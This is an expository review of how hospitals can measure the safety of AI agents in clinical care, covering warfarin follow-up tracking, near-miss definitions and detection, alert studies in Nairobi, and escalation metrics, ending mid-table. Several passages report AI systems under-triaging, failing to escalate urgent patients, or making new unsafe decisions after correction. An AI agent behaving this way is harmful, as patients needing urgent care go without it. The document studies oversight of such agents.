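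People can also close an obligation without evidence. Carolyn Cooper, New Zealand's Deputy Health and Disability Commissioner, investigated the death of a man whose pharmacy managed his warfarin in 2021 with software that calculated doses. A doctor had to review any INR outside the range of 1.5 to 4.0. The man's INR was 1.2 on 17 August, 1.4 two days later, 2.9 on 24 August and 5.6 on 7 September. For all three results outside the range, the pharmacist ticked a box to indicate that they had been reviewed, but Cooper found that he had not made sure a doctor reviewed them. The pharmacy had assumed that the doctor was receiving alerts and that silence meant approval, but the email address in the system was wrong. The man had a brain bleed the day after the last test and died. Under Liu and Liu's rules, a tick would not have closed the entry without evidence of the doctor's review.

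Even a well-kept ledger can only track obligations that someone has entered. If the travelling patient takes an antibiotic and tells nobody, the ledger will show a test due in several weeks when the patient needs one within days.

### The same failure without AI

Care can drift in this way without AI. An 83-year-old woman in Auckland died in September 2021 with bleeding in and around her brain and an INR above 10. According to *HDC decision*, a commentary from the Royal New Zealand College of General Practitioners, she had gone about 18 months without an INR test. In that time, three practitioners issued five repeat prescriptions for warfarin, and the practice ordered four other blood tests without adding an INR to any of them.

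In an American lawsuit summarised by MDedge, a nurse left a voicemail for the nurse of a patient's primary care doctor. The patient died of a clot in the lung 25 days later. The orthopaedic surgeon said monitoring the patient's warfarin was an internist's job, and the primary care doctor said it was not hers after the patient left a nursing facility. The systematic review *Communicating blood test results in primary care* found that clinicians, other staff and patients were also often unclear about who had to follow up test results.

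These cases do not prove that harm can come from acceptable steps alone, because investigators criticised the pharmacist's advice in New Zealand and the Auckland practice admitted that its staff should not have kept prescribing without tests. A case from England comes closer to Liu and Liu's pattern. *Lacey Heath* (Hayes, 2026), a coroner's report, describes a 34-year-old woman with a mechanical heart valve whose clinicians tested her and tried several treatments but could not keep her INR in range. This went on for a protracted period, yet nobody escalated the problem and her appointments stayed on the same schedule. The clinic's electronic records contained little beyond INR results and doses. A clot eventually blocked the valve. Hayes did find failings, but largely in the response to a pattern that no single reading would have revealed.

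In *Safety analysis over time*, Vincent, Carthey and colleagues (2017) had already argued, without reference to AI, that safety analysis should cover much longer periods because patients now live for years with several illnesses. Liu and Liu also draw on older research into how organisations drift towards accidents. An agent mainly changes the scale of the harm, because one with a faulty rule for closing tasks could repeat the error for every patient it follows, whereas a forgetful doctor endangers only his or her own patients.

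### Whether a reminder system would be enough

Familiar measures can solve much of the problem in the warfarin example without the concept of a recovery margin. In 2016, Witt and colleagues recommended tracking patients systematically, reminding those who miss a test, and arranging INR monitoring during travel. A clinic that followed this advice would probably have noticed the overdue test. The NZ Herald reported that after the Auckland death, the clinic created a register of warfarin patients and appointed an "INR Champion" to check it weekly and pursue overdue tests.

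But reminders alone may achieve little. In *A Multilevel Primary Care Intervention to Improve Follow-Up* (2023), Atlas, Tosteson and colleagues randomised 44 American primary care practices with 11,980 patients overdue for follow-up of an abnormal cancer screening result. The table shows how many patients completed the recommended follow-up within 120 days.

| What the practice's patients received | Completed follow-up |
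| --- | --- |
| Usual care | 22.9% |
| Reminders in the electronic record | 22.7% |
| Reminders, a letter and a phone call | 31.0% |
| Reminders, a letter and a call from a navigator who helped with social barriers | 31.4% |

Staff and patients usually saw the electronic reminders around the time of a visit, so an overdue patient with no appointment could easily miss them. Contacting patients directly helped, but more than two-thirds still had not completed follow-up after four months. These percentages come from cancer screening and may not apply to warfarin care, where patients expect frequent tests. The trial does suggest that a reminder needs someone who will act on it. Many practices don't have such reminders. *Primary Care Practitioner Perceptions on the Follow-up of Abnormal Cancer Screening*, a survey of 275 primary care practitioners, found that only 14.5% had automatic alerts about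 overdue follow-up of abnormal cervical screening results for patients who were not already coming in.

A good tracking system, with someone responsible for it, would therefore solve most of the warfarin case, and the ledger is largely a stricter version of such a system. Liu and Liu's more distinctive proposal is to tie tracking to the agent's permissions. An ordinary reminder system would alert staff to an overdue test but would not stop the agent from postponing it again.

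### What would count against the framework

Nobody has yet tested the framework in clinical care, and Liu and Liu describe its safety benefits as hypotheses. They propose two tests. In the first, researchers would check whether a poor recovery margin predicts failures to escalate, unsafe persistence or difficult takeovers better than illness severity and the agent's task performance do. In the second, they would compare the whole system with established safeguards to see whether it reduces these failures without causing too many unnecessary escalations or too much work.

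Liu and Liu accept that negative results from large enough studies would count against their framework, but they say such results would call for reassessment of the framework "or its operationalization". Supporters could therefore blame the chosen indicators and try again. A fair test would need indicators and thresholds fixed in advance. Even a positive result would not show that fewer patients bled or developed clots.

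Liu and Liu note that agents in *PatientAgentBench* completed 93–100% of their tasks but scored between 32% and 88% for triage quality. Completing a task is therefore different from handling a patient safely. Existing benchmarks also do not track what an agent leaves undone from one episode of care to the next, so they cannot settle whether harm builds up over time. Liu and Liu suggest starting with warfarin scenarios and simulations, then running the agent in "shadow mode", where it does not act on patients, before clinicians give it limited authority.

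The extra safeguards have drawbacks, including more interruptions and the risk that clinicians approve requests out of habit. Liu and Liu expect them to add little for limited tasks that end with a clinician's review. A warfarin clinic already does most of what the ledger is for if a pharmacist checks every INR and calls every patient who misses a test.

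## Near misses: what counts and what they predict

A pharmacist who checks every INR will sometimes catch an AI agent's mistake before it hurts anyone. A hospital that records these near misses can find a dangerous fault without waiting for an injury. But clinicians constantly change an agent's drafts, often for reasons unrelated to safety. The hospital has to decide which changes count as near misses, and what it can infer from their number about the errors nobody catches.

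### Choosing a definition

The AHRQ PSNet primer defines a near miss broadly, including errors that reached the patient but caused no harm, while WHO's narrower definition excludes them. AHRQ's Common Formats also use the narrow definition, and class anything that reached the patient as an "incident", whether or not it caused harm.

Other organisations also disagree about what counts as a near miss. If a patient recognises a wrong medicine and refuses it, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) classifies the event as an incident, not a near miss. The Betsy Lehman Center defines near misses broadly and includes cases where a patient with a penicillin allergy receives penicillin and happens not to react. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, a study from China, found that most nurses could not tell near misses from adverse events and hazards.

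The narrow definition works well for pills, which reach a patient at a definite moment. It is harder to say when a misleading summary in the medical record, or an agent's failure to arrange a blood test, has reached a patient. The broad definition therefore suits agents better, because it depends only on whether the error could have caused harm and whether it did.

The broad definition's weakness is that it groups very different events together. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* describes two taxonomies that divide harmless events into four categories, according to whether the error reached the patient and whether somebody intervened. A hospital that uses the broad definition and records those two facts can still count near misses under the narrow definition.

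The Common Formats count unsafe conditions separately from near misses. Counting an event as a near miss only if it involves an identifiable patient keeps the two apart. Suppose someone sets an agent's potassium alarm too high. The setting is one unsafe condition until it affects a patient's care. If it then suppresses warnings for 40 patients and none of them is harmed, those are 40 near misses with a single cause.

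### Edits, unread suggestions and other hard cases

The table applies both definitions to errors that an AI agent might make. In each case, the output could cause harm if someone acted on it.

| Case | Narrow definition | Broad definition | What prevented harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A doctor corrects the dose in the agent's draft | Near miss | Near miss | A check |
| A doctor never opens the agent's suggestion | Near miss | Near miss | Chance |
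| The agent advises a patient, who does not follow the advice | Incident without harm | Near miss | The patient's judgement, or chance |
| The agent corrects itself before anyone could act | Neither | Neither | The agent's own processing |
| The agent corrects itself after messaging a patient, who has not yet acted | Incident without harm | Near miss | The correction, and chance |

Clinicians' edits to AI output are the most common possible near misses and the hardest to classify. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals review AI errors and near misses the way surgeons review deaths and complications. The proposed intake form records what a safe output would have been and what harm could plausibly have followed if someone had acted on the actual one. In one of the paper's illustrative cases, an AI system recommends an antibiotic that strengthens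 the effect of warfarin to an older patient who takes warfarin. If a doctor changed the antibiotic, that edit would count as a near miss because it prevented a possible bleed, while shortening the accompanying letter would not count.

Many edits fall between these. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in doctors' own orders. It treats a changed order as an error if the original was unintended, clinically inappropriate, or resulted from a lack of knowledge or a failure to follow protocol. The change does not indicate an error if both versions were appropriate, if the pharmacy lacked the first drug, or if new information arrived after the order. Replacing one 40 mg tablet with two 20 mg tablets is routine, and changing an insulin dose from 29 units to 30 usually is too, but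 a change from 3 units to 30 probably corrects an error.

A wrong draft may still be harmless. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score AI decisions separately for clinical validity and for potential harm, because a test can be unjustified without endangering anyone. They call a decision potentially unsafe if the credible harm is moderate or severe. A similar threshold would keep trivial corrections out of a hospital's near-miss count.

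An error in the draft can still be a near miss when the doctor corrects it, even though the doctor is supposed to check the draft and the system has worked as designed. Hospitals also employ pharmacists to check prescriptions, and a fatal dose that a pharmacist stops is still a near miss. The hospital needs to know how often it depends on these checks.

A hospital can't ask clinicians to report every correction. A nurse interviewed for *Fix and forget or fix and report* described picking up the wrong intravenous fluid during a busy shift, noticing, and putting it back. She had been told to file a report for this, and said that staff "would drown in paperwork" if they did. When clinicians correct an AI agent's work, software can record each edit automatically and pass on only those that change a drug, a dose, a test or the urgency of a case. A clinician would then judge which of these were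 near misses.

A wrong suggestion that nobody read is a more worrying near miss, because no check took place. If the log shows only that the doctor did not follow the suggestion, the hospital may credit the doctor with catching an error the doctor never saw. The hospital therefore needs to record whether anyone opened the message, although opening it does not prove that anyone read it.

Unsafe advice that a patient does not follow is similarly hard to interpret. The patient may have recognised the danger, forgotten, or found the pharmacy closed. A patient who avoids bad advice by ignoring everything the agent sends will also miss its good advice. Unsafe advice remains a danger until someone withdraws it, because the patient may still follow it later.

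An error that an agent corrects itself matters if someone could have acted on it before the correction. A wrong dose that the agent considers and discards before producing a draft is like a doctor's passing thought. Once the dose is in an order or a message, a correction five minutes later may come too late.

Hospitals should not rely on AI systems to correct themselves, even after a clinician has rejected their output. Chen and colleagues replayed 300 patient cases, releasing the evidence in stages, and examined 150 initial errors by AI systems. When the systems were only told that their answer was rejected and asked to reconsider, they resolved 24.8% of these errors. When they received a specific correction with reasons, they resolved 73.6%, but in 30.2% of cases a new potentially unsafe decision followed within two stages. These replays suggest that after a near miss a reviewer should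 also check what the system did next.

### Finding near misses without reports

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, developed a way to find one type of near miss without anyone reporting it. Their retract-and-reorder measure searches hospital ordering records for cases where a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. Most likely, the clinician had the wrong patient's record open and noticed.

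The researchers investigated 223 of these events in 2010 and confirmed that 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. Using the measure, they estimated that clinicians at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. The earlier estimate, based on voluntary reports, was about nine a year at an average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

The time windows affect what proportion of events are actual errors. *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures* (Adelman, 2022) describes a second test in a different hospital system, where telephone interviews with clinicians confirmed 188 of 245 events (76.7%). Extending the time allowed for cancelling from 10 to 30 minutes added 84 events, of which only 24 were wrong-patient orders. Clinicians who cancel after 20 minutes usually do so for some other reason.

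For other errors, longer windows work well. Spector and colleagues looked for medication orders that clinicians cancelled and replaced with the same drug at a different frequency. When the windows were 5 minutes to cancel and 2 minutes to reorder, 90% of the events were errors. Extending them to 30 and 10 minutes more than doubled the number of events found, and 86% were errors. A hospital that adapted the method to an AI agent would have to test the windows separately for each type of error.

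When researchers are testing a measure, they run the search every half hour, which lets them telephone clinicians while the event is still fresh. From these interviews, they attributed 80.6% of wrong-patient orders to interruptions and only 10.6% to clicking on the adjacent name in a list, which experts had assumed caused most of them.

The measure also finds enough events for researchers to test safety improvements, which would be nearly impossible with nine reports per hospital per year.

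| Change | Type of study | Retract-and-reorder events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians click to confirm the patient's identity | Randomised trial, 4,028 clinicians | Odds 16% lower |
| Clinicians re-enter the patient's initials, sex and age | Same trial | Odds 40% lower |
| Newborns' temporary names include the mother's first name | Before-and-after study in one intensive care unit | Odds 36% lower |
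| Clinicians can open one patient record at a time, not four | Randomised trial, 3,356 clinicians | No reduction |
| The record displays the patient's photograph | Observational study in a children's hospital system | Odds 40% lower |

The photograph result comes from *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024). The trial of open records matters most for policy. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups* explains that health technology officers had disagreed about whether to restrict access. US government guidance, based on expert opinion, had recommended a limit of one open record, but the trial of 12.1 million orders did not support that limit.

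Whatever the window, retract-and-reorder detects only errors that someone noticed quickly, and its confirmation rate of 76% doesn't measure how many others went unnoticed. The interviews also took place on weekdays during office hours, with whichever clinicians the researchers could reach.

The existing searches would also miss an agent's mistakes, because they exclude orders created by computers and require the same clinician to place and cancel the order. A search designed for agents would look for a machine's order that a human cancels and replaces. Spector and colleagues suggest a similar search for human teams, in which a supervising doctor cancels a trainee's order. The search for agents would need its own interviews to establish how often the replacement corrected an error.

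### Hidden alerts in Nairobi

Software can also look for errors that nobody has noticed. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied this at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Their tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read clinicians' notes during a visit and respond with a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians could ignore a yellow signal but had to acknowledge a red one before continuing, and they still made every decision.

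Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult between January and April 2025. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. For the other clinicians, the tool ran in "shadow mode", in which it recorded the alerts they could have received but did not display them.

Independent doctors reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. The share of patients who said they were not feeling better after eight days did not differ significantly between the groups (3.8% with AI Consult, 4.3% without). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

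Penda's staff can report harm and near misses through an internal system. They filed 12 reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about the other patients. The researchers reviewed each report individually.

- In three cases without access to the tool, hidden red alerts might have prevented the lapse if the clinician had seen and followed them. They concerned a missed investigation for anaemia, an unsafe prescription for a newborn, and a young adult with chest pain who died.
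- In three cases in the AI group, the tool produced warnings that would probably have prevented or reduced harm if the clinician had seen or heeded them. One patient, an infant with low oxygen levels, died early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear reliably.
- In another three AI cases, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. One involved a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.
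- In the remaining three, two without the tool and one with it, the tool could not have helped because the necessary details were missing from the record or the patient had left.

The hidden alerts are weaker evidence that the tool would have prevented harm than they seem, even in the case of the young adult, where the evidence seems strongest. About 40% of all visits in the comparison group ended with an unresolved red alert, so a clinician who could see the alerts would have faced them often. In the AI group, about 20% of visits still ended in red after Penda began coaching staff to respond. A reviewer who starts from a death and finds a red alert will overestimate how clearly the alert stood out at the time.

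A red alert is also not a near miss by itself. The reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment alert was red, but also in 34% of those where it was green. For investigations such as blood tests, error rates did not differ significantly by alert colour. The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. Red alerts therefore work best as a trigger for human review, like cancelled orders.

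None of the 12 reports involved AI Consult creating a new danger. This is limited reassurance, because staff filed only about one report per 3,300 visits, while reviewers found treatment errors in a large share of the visits they sampled. An earlier internal audit provides more direct evidence. Penda's quality team examined 100 randomly chosen uses of the previous version of AI Consult and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. A sample of 99 cannot rule out a true rate of harmful advice of up to about 3%.

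### Whether near misses predict harm

The case for counting near misses usually goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that out of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers concluded that they could prevent rare disasters by reducing the many harmless accidents.

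This conclusion depends on the common-cause hypothesis, which holds that near misses and harmful events have the same causes and differ mainly in luck. The hypothesis doesn't require Heinrich's fixed ratio of near misses to injuries. Falls on slippery floors and overdoses could each have the same causes as their near misses, even if that ratio were very different for the two.

Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf found some support for the hypothesis in British railway incidents (*Accident versus near miss causation*, 2004). They compared how often 21 types of cause contributed to near misses, to damage, and to injuries or deaths, and found significant differences for only three types. They also pointed out that earlier writers had often confused the hypothesis with the ratio.

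Managers can misjudge safety when they combine different kinds of event. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers had taken low rates of personal injury as a sign that the plant was safe, but preventing falls and cuts does little to prevent an explosion. In aviation, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000) found that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended to have a lower risk of passenger deaths. More thorough reporting at the safer airlines may explain part of this, but avoiding the airlines with the most incidents would not have made a passenger safer.

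In medicine, people often assert the hypothesis without testing it. Adelman's 2022 report says only that safety experts have "posited" a shared causal pathway. Spector and colleagues, some of whom worked on the same project, state it as fact and add that near misses can be up to 100 times as frequent as errors that reach patients.

According to Adelman, clinicians caught 93% of their own wrong-patient orders, and 97% of wrong-patient orders resulted from slips and lapses such as clicking on the wrong name. By contrast, 62% to 69% of errors in dose, frequency and route began with a wrong plan, often because the clinician had not adjusted for the patient's weight or test results. Pharmacists and other colleagues caught many of these errors. A doctor who believes a wrong dose is right has no reason to cancel it, so such errors are less likely to become near misses unless somebody else checks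 the order.

Harm requires both an error and the failure of whatever would normally catch it. Near misses provide good evidence about the causes of errors but much less about why checks fail, because in most near misses a check succeeded. With an AI agent, the errors that are caught could differ greatly from those that cause harm. Doctors may easily spot an adult dose in a child's prescription but not notice that a plausible summary omits last year's bleed. A hospital could then collect hundreds of near-miss reports about doses without learning anything about omissions in summaries.

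The common-cause hypothesis is therefore more credible for narrowly defined errors. If clinicians who re-enter a patient's initials place 40% fewer orders that they later retract, they probably also place fewer wrong-patient orders that nobody notices. This assumes that re-entering the initials does not affect how often they notice mistakes. The trial did not measure whether fewer patients received the wrong treatment.

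### When a near miss reassures people

People do not always treat a near miss as a warning. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge a space mission manager who had made questionable decisions. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk with a simulated Mars rover.

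A clinic could make the same mistake with an agent. If the agent drafts a dangerous dose three times and a pharmacist stops it each time, staff may conclude that the safeguards are excellent. They may then give the agent more freedom, or send the pharmacist fewer of its drafts.

The way people describe a near miss seems to matter. In later experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that near misses made people more cautious when the account emphasised how close the disaster had been. This supports asking for the potential harm on the intake form, as Mui and colleagues do. "Patient would have received ten times the intended dose" is harder to dismiss than "Pharmacist corrected dose", which describes the same event but sounds like a success.

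### What a rising count means

The number of reported near misses, like the number of adverse event reports, depends on how many errors occur and how readily staff report them. It also depends on what share of the errors people catch, which can be low. Chen and colleagues cite a deployment in which 67 of 115 harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation, so clinicians stopped at most 48.

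In this invented example, an agent begins by producing 100 dangerous drafts a month. Clinicians catch 80 and report a quarter of those.

| What changes | Dangerous drafts | Caught | Reported as near misses | Not caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| The agent becomes less reliable | 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| Staff report twice as often | 100 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Staff check less carefully | 100 | 40 | 10 | 60 |

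The number of reported near misses doubles when the agent deteriorates, but also when staff report more of them. It halves in the most dangerous situation, when three times as many errors get through. Recording edits automatically would keep changes in staff reporting from affecting the count, but careless checking would still lower it.

*Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) proposes a three-level framework to help managers interpret such changes. At the first level, a hospital calculates near misses per 1,000 patient-days and plots them on a control chart, which shows whether a change is larger than chance would normally produce. At the second level, it calculates separate rates for different kinds of work, such as near misses per 10,000 doses in a pharmacy. At the third level, it weights each near miss by the harm that could have followed, tracks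 whether the hospital acted on it, and compares the results with rates of harm, total reports and surveys of staff attitudes.

As'ad's hypothetical hospital has 10 near misses and 50 harmful incidents in 50,000 patient-days, or 0.2 near misses per 1,000 patient-days. From these counts alone, a manager could suspect under-reporting, since near misses should outnumber injuries. A standard control chart would detect little with so few events. Its limits lie three standard deviations from the average, or roughly 1 to 19 for an average of 10, so near misses could almost double without triggering a signal.

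The weighted index gives a minor near miss one point and a catastrophic one five, so the 10 events score 19 in total. Five minor near misses would count as much as one that could have killed a patient. Because the index is a sum, it also rises when staff report more. The measure of learning can penalise better reporting too. As'ad divides the number of corrective actions taken within 90 days by the number of near misses, so three actions for these 10 events give 30%. If staff reported 100 near misses and the hospital still took three actions, the result would fall to 3%.

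The most useful part of the framework is its comparison of near misses with other data. If near misses rise while harm falls or stays the same, As'ad suggests that staff are probably catching and reporting more. If near misses and total reports both rise, reporting may have improved while the hospital is also under greater strain. If near misses and harm both fall, managers should check whether staff have stopped reporting before treating this as an improvement.

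As'ad derived these interpretations from the literature and has not tested them in a hospital. They also omit the combination in the last row of the invented example, where near misses fall and harm rises. A hospital should expect this combination if clinicians come to trust an agent and approve its drafts with less scrutiny, as some do in experiments. The harm may take months to appear in the hospital's figures, so a manager who wants to know sooner will need someone to review a sample of the drafts that clinicians approved unchanged.

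## Failure to escalate

To find the cases that an agent should have passed to a clinician but didn't, a hospital has to decide beforehand which patients need a clinician and then check whether the agent reached one in time. Reviewing approved drafts won't reveal these cases, because the agent may have sent nothing.

### Patients who deteriorate on the ward

Researchers have studied a similar problem among hospital patients since the early 1990s. In 1992 Jeffrey Silber and colleagues published a study of deaths among Medicare patients after gallbladder and prostate operations. They measured how often patients developed complications and, separately, how often patients with complications died, which they called "failure to rescue". Complications depended mostly on how ill patients were before surgery, whereas failure to rescue depended more on the hospital.

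Amir Ghaferi, John Birkmeyer and Justin Dimick found a similar pattern in 2009 among 84,730 surgical patients. About a quarter of patients developed complications in both the hospitals with the lowest death rates and those with the highest. But among patients with major complications, 12.5% died in the low-mortality hospitals and 21.4% died in the high-mortality hospitals.

Failure to rescue measures deaths among patients who develop complications. It includes patients who died despite prompt treatment and omits those who survived a dangerous delay, so it is an imperfect measure of whether staff called for help. Its denominator is still a useful model for AI because it excludes uneventful operations, which would otherwise lower the rate.

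To get help to deteriorating patients sooner, many hospitals gave ward staff written criteria for calling an emergency team, such as very low blood pressure, but staff often do not call. In the MERIT trial of 23 Australian hospitals, which Ken Hillman and colleagues published in 2005, staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The teams did not significantly reduce the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. Staff may have called too rarely for the teams to make a difference, but the result is also a reason not to assume that more escalation means less harm.

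Staff sometimes recognise the warning signs and still do not call for help. In a small survey of Australian wards in 2012, Shearer and colleagues found that about two in five unstable patients had not received the response required by the protocol, although most of the staff caring for them knew the patients met the criteria. An AI agent would not be deterred by fear of annoying a senior doctor, but it can also detect a warning sign and then treat it as something that can wait.

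### Four things to fix in advance

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) recommends that health systems set escalation criteria before they automate a task. It also lists missed and delayed escalations among the data that a patient-facing system can routinely produce. To count these events consistently, a hospital has to decide four things. The values in this example from a kidney clinic are invented.

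| What to fix | Example | What can go wrong otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The condition that calls for a human | A potassium result of 6.5 mmol/L or higher | Reviewers decide afterwards, when they already know how the patient fared |
| The person the agent must reach | The kidney doctor on call | A message to a shared inbox counts as a success |
| The deadline | One hour after the laboratory releases the result | A message that someone reads on Monday counts the same as one read on Friday |
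| Proof of delivery | A log showing that the doctor opened the message or answered the phone | "Sent" counts as "received" |

Evaluators should measure time to escalation from when a result becomes available to the agent, not from when the agent recognises the problem, so that results it overlooks also count as late.

Proof of delivery matters because senders tend to assume that their messages arrive, as the pharmacy did in the New Zealand warfarin case.

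A failure to escalate is different from a missed diagnosis. An agent can correctly escalate a potassium result of 6.8 without identifying the cause, or identify an illness but underestimate its urgency. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's consumer health chatbot recognised early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but some of its replies advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. A hospital that checked only diagnoses would count those replies as correct.

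An escalation succeeds if it reaches the right doctor in time, even if the doctor then does nothing. The hospital should record that case as a handoff breakdown, because changing the agent's escalation rules would not fix it. A message that nobody opens before the deadline has not reached anyone, so the case is a failure to escalate. It is also a near miss if the patient comes to no harm, so a hospital that totals its safety events should count it only once.

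### Cases that test the definition

Suppose a hospital's agent tells a patient with chest pain to go to hospital but doesn't contact a clinician, and nobody checks whether the patient went. If the hospital's rules require the agent to reach a clinician, it has failed to escalate, even if its advice was good. A consumer chatbot with no clinic behind it can reach only the patient, so researchers can judge only whether its advice was urgent enough. They call advice that is less urgent than the case requires "under-triage" and advice that is more urgent "over-triage". A hospital's agent can also alert a clinician, and its rules should require it to do so in an emergency.

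The patient might refuse to go. Adults who understand the risk are entitled to refuse, so the refusal itself is not a failure. But someone has to check that the patient understands, and a patient confused by an infection or low blood sugar may not. The safest rule is for the agent to escalate every refusal to a clinician. The escalation succeeds if a clinician learns of the refusal before the deadline, whatever the patient decides.

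When a patient obviously needed help but no written escalation criterion covered the case, a reasonable compromise is to record it separately as a gap in the criteria, which is an unsafe condition in AHRQ's terms. Counting it as a failure to escalate would let reviewers invent rules in hindsight, but ignoring it would reward hospitals for having few criteria, since an agent can't break a rule that doesn't exist. The hospital can then add the missing criterion and count any later cases in which the agent meets it and doesn't escalate. Reviewers who look for these gaps should not know how each patient fared.

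The last difficult case is an agent that sends its message correctly when no clinician is available. This counts as a failure to escalate because the patient needed a person and did not reach one. Excluding it because the software worked would hide a danger that the hospital can fix by paying for cover, giving the agent a second person to contact, or switching the agent off at night. Investigators should record understaffing as the cause so that nobody wastes time retraining the model.

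### Missed and needless escalations

A hospital has to measure both missed and unnecessary escalations, because an agent that escalates everything will never miss a case that needs human attention. The under-escalation rate is the share of cases needing human attention that the agent did not escalate. The over-escalation rate is the share of cases not needing human attention that it did escalate. Researchers often report the same information as sensitivity (one minus the under-escalation rate) and specificity (one minus the over-escalation rate).

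Measuring failures to escalate across all cases, instead of only high-risk ones, can make an agent look much safer. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. Grok 4.1 under-triaged in 13.3% of its 150 responses, but in 22% of the 50 about high-risk cases. For ChatGPT-5.5 the figures were 4.7% and 8%. Most patients who contact a clinic are not in danger, so the gap between the overall and high-risk rates could be far wider in practice.

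Suppose an agent handles 10,000 contacts, of which 100 are urgent. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it catches 90 urgent cases, misses 10, and needlessly escalates 495 of the other 9,900 contacts. Despite the high sensitivity and specificity, only about 15% of its escalations are warranted. The table compares this agent with three others.

| Agent | Escalations | Urgent cases caught | Urgent cases missed | Needless escalations | Share warranted |
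| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 585 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Escalates 585 contacts at random | 585 | about 6 | about 94 | about 579 | 1% |
| 99% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 2,079 | 99 | 1 | 1,980 | 5% |
| 80% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 278 | 80 | 20 | 198 | 29% |

The first two agents have the same escalation rate, 5.85%, but the second misses almost every urgent case. The rate alone is therefore not a measure of safety. Changes in the rate are also hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that the agent has become more cautious or that the patients have become sicker.

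Ramaswamy and colleagues regard over-triage as the less serious error because it mainly increases the use of health services, while under-triage can delay or prevent life-saving treatment. That is true for a single patient, but the time spent on needless escalations adds up. If a clinician spends five minutes on each escalation, the first agent's 495 needless ones take 41 hours. Each further gain in sensitivity also tends to add more needless escalations per urgent case caught. Moving from the agent with 80% sensitivity to the one with 90% catches 10 more urgent cases but adds 297 needless escalations, or about 30 per case. Moving from 90% to 99% adds 165 for each additional case. A clinic might accept 165 needless escalations to find one more patient in danger if each were a short phone call, but not if each were an ambulance journey.

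Needless escalations can also delay urgent ones. Suppose the clinic's staff can answer only 400 escalations within the deadline and take them in no particular order. They would reach about 62 of the first agent's 90 urgent cases in time, so 38 urgent patients, including the 10 the agent never escalated, would not reach a clinician before the deadline. With the agent that has 80% sensitivity, staff could answer all 278 escalations, and 20 urgent patients would go without timely help. The less sensitive agent would be safer in this clinic, although sorting the queue by urgency or hiring more staff might be a better solution. Poursoltan and colleagues therefore treat the remaining human workload as part of evaluating an automated system.

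### Strong and weak models in simulated clinics

*PatientAgentBench*, which researchers at Amazon released in July 2026, tests whether agents notice that an ordinary request may hide a medical problem. One language model plays a patient and another acts as the clinic's agent. The agent can see the patient's medical record but has to ask why the patient is making contact. It has 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments, requesting refills and messaging the patient's doctor. Each conversation lasts up to 15 turns.

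In the paper's example, two agents receive the same request. One correctly books an appointment without asking how severe the symptoms are. The other asks, notices a risk from the patient's medication, and arranges an urgent remote consultation. Both get the same score for correct tool use but very different scores for safety and triage.

Two language models then grade each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, with an average of 3 as the pass mark. The triage grade covers whether the agent asked relevant questions, assessed the condition sensibly and recommended the right level of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Ten models each handled the same 1,200 scenarios. The table shows the share of conversations that passed.

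| Model | Task completion | Clinical safety | Triage quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 98% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 98% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 91% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 80% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 94% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99% | 79% | 32% |
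| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93% | 56% | 32% |

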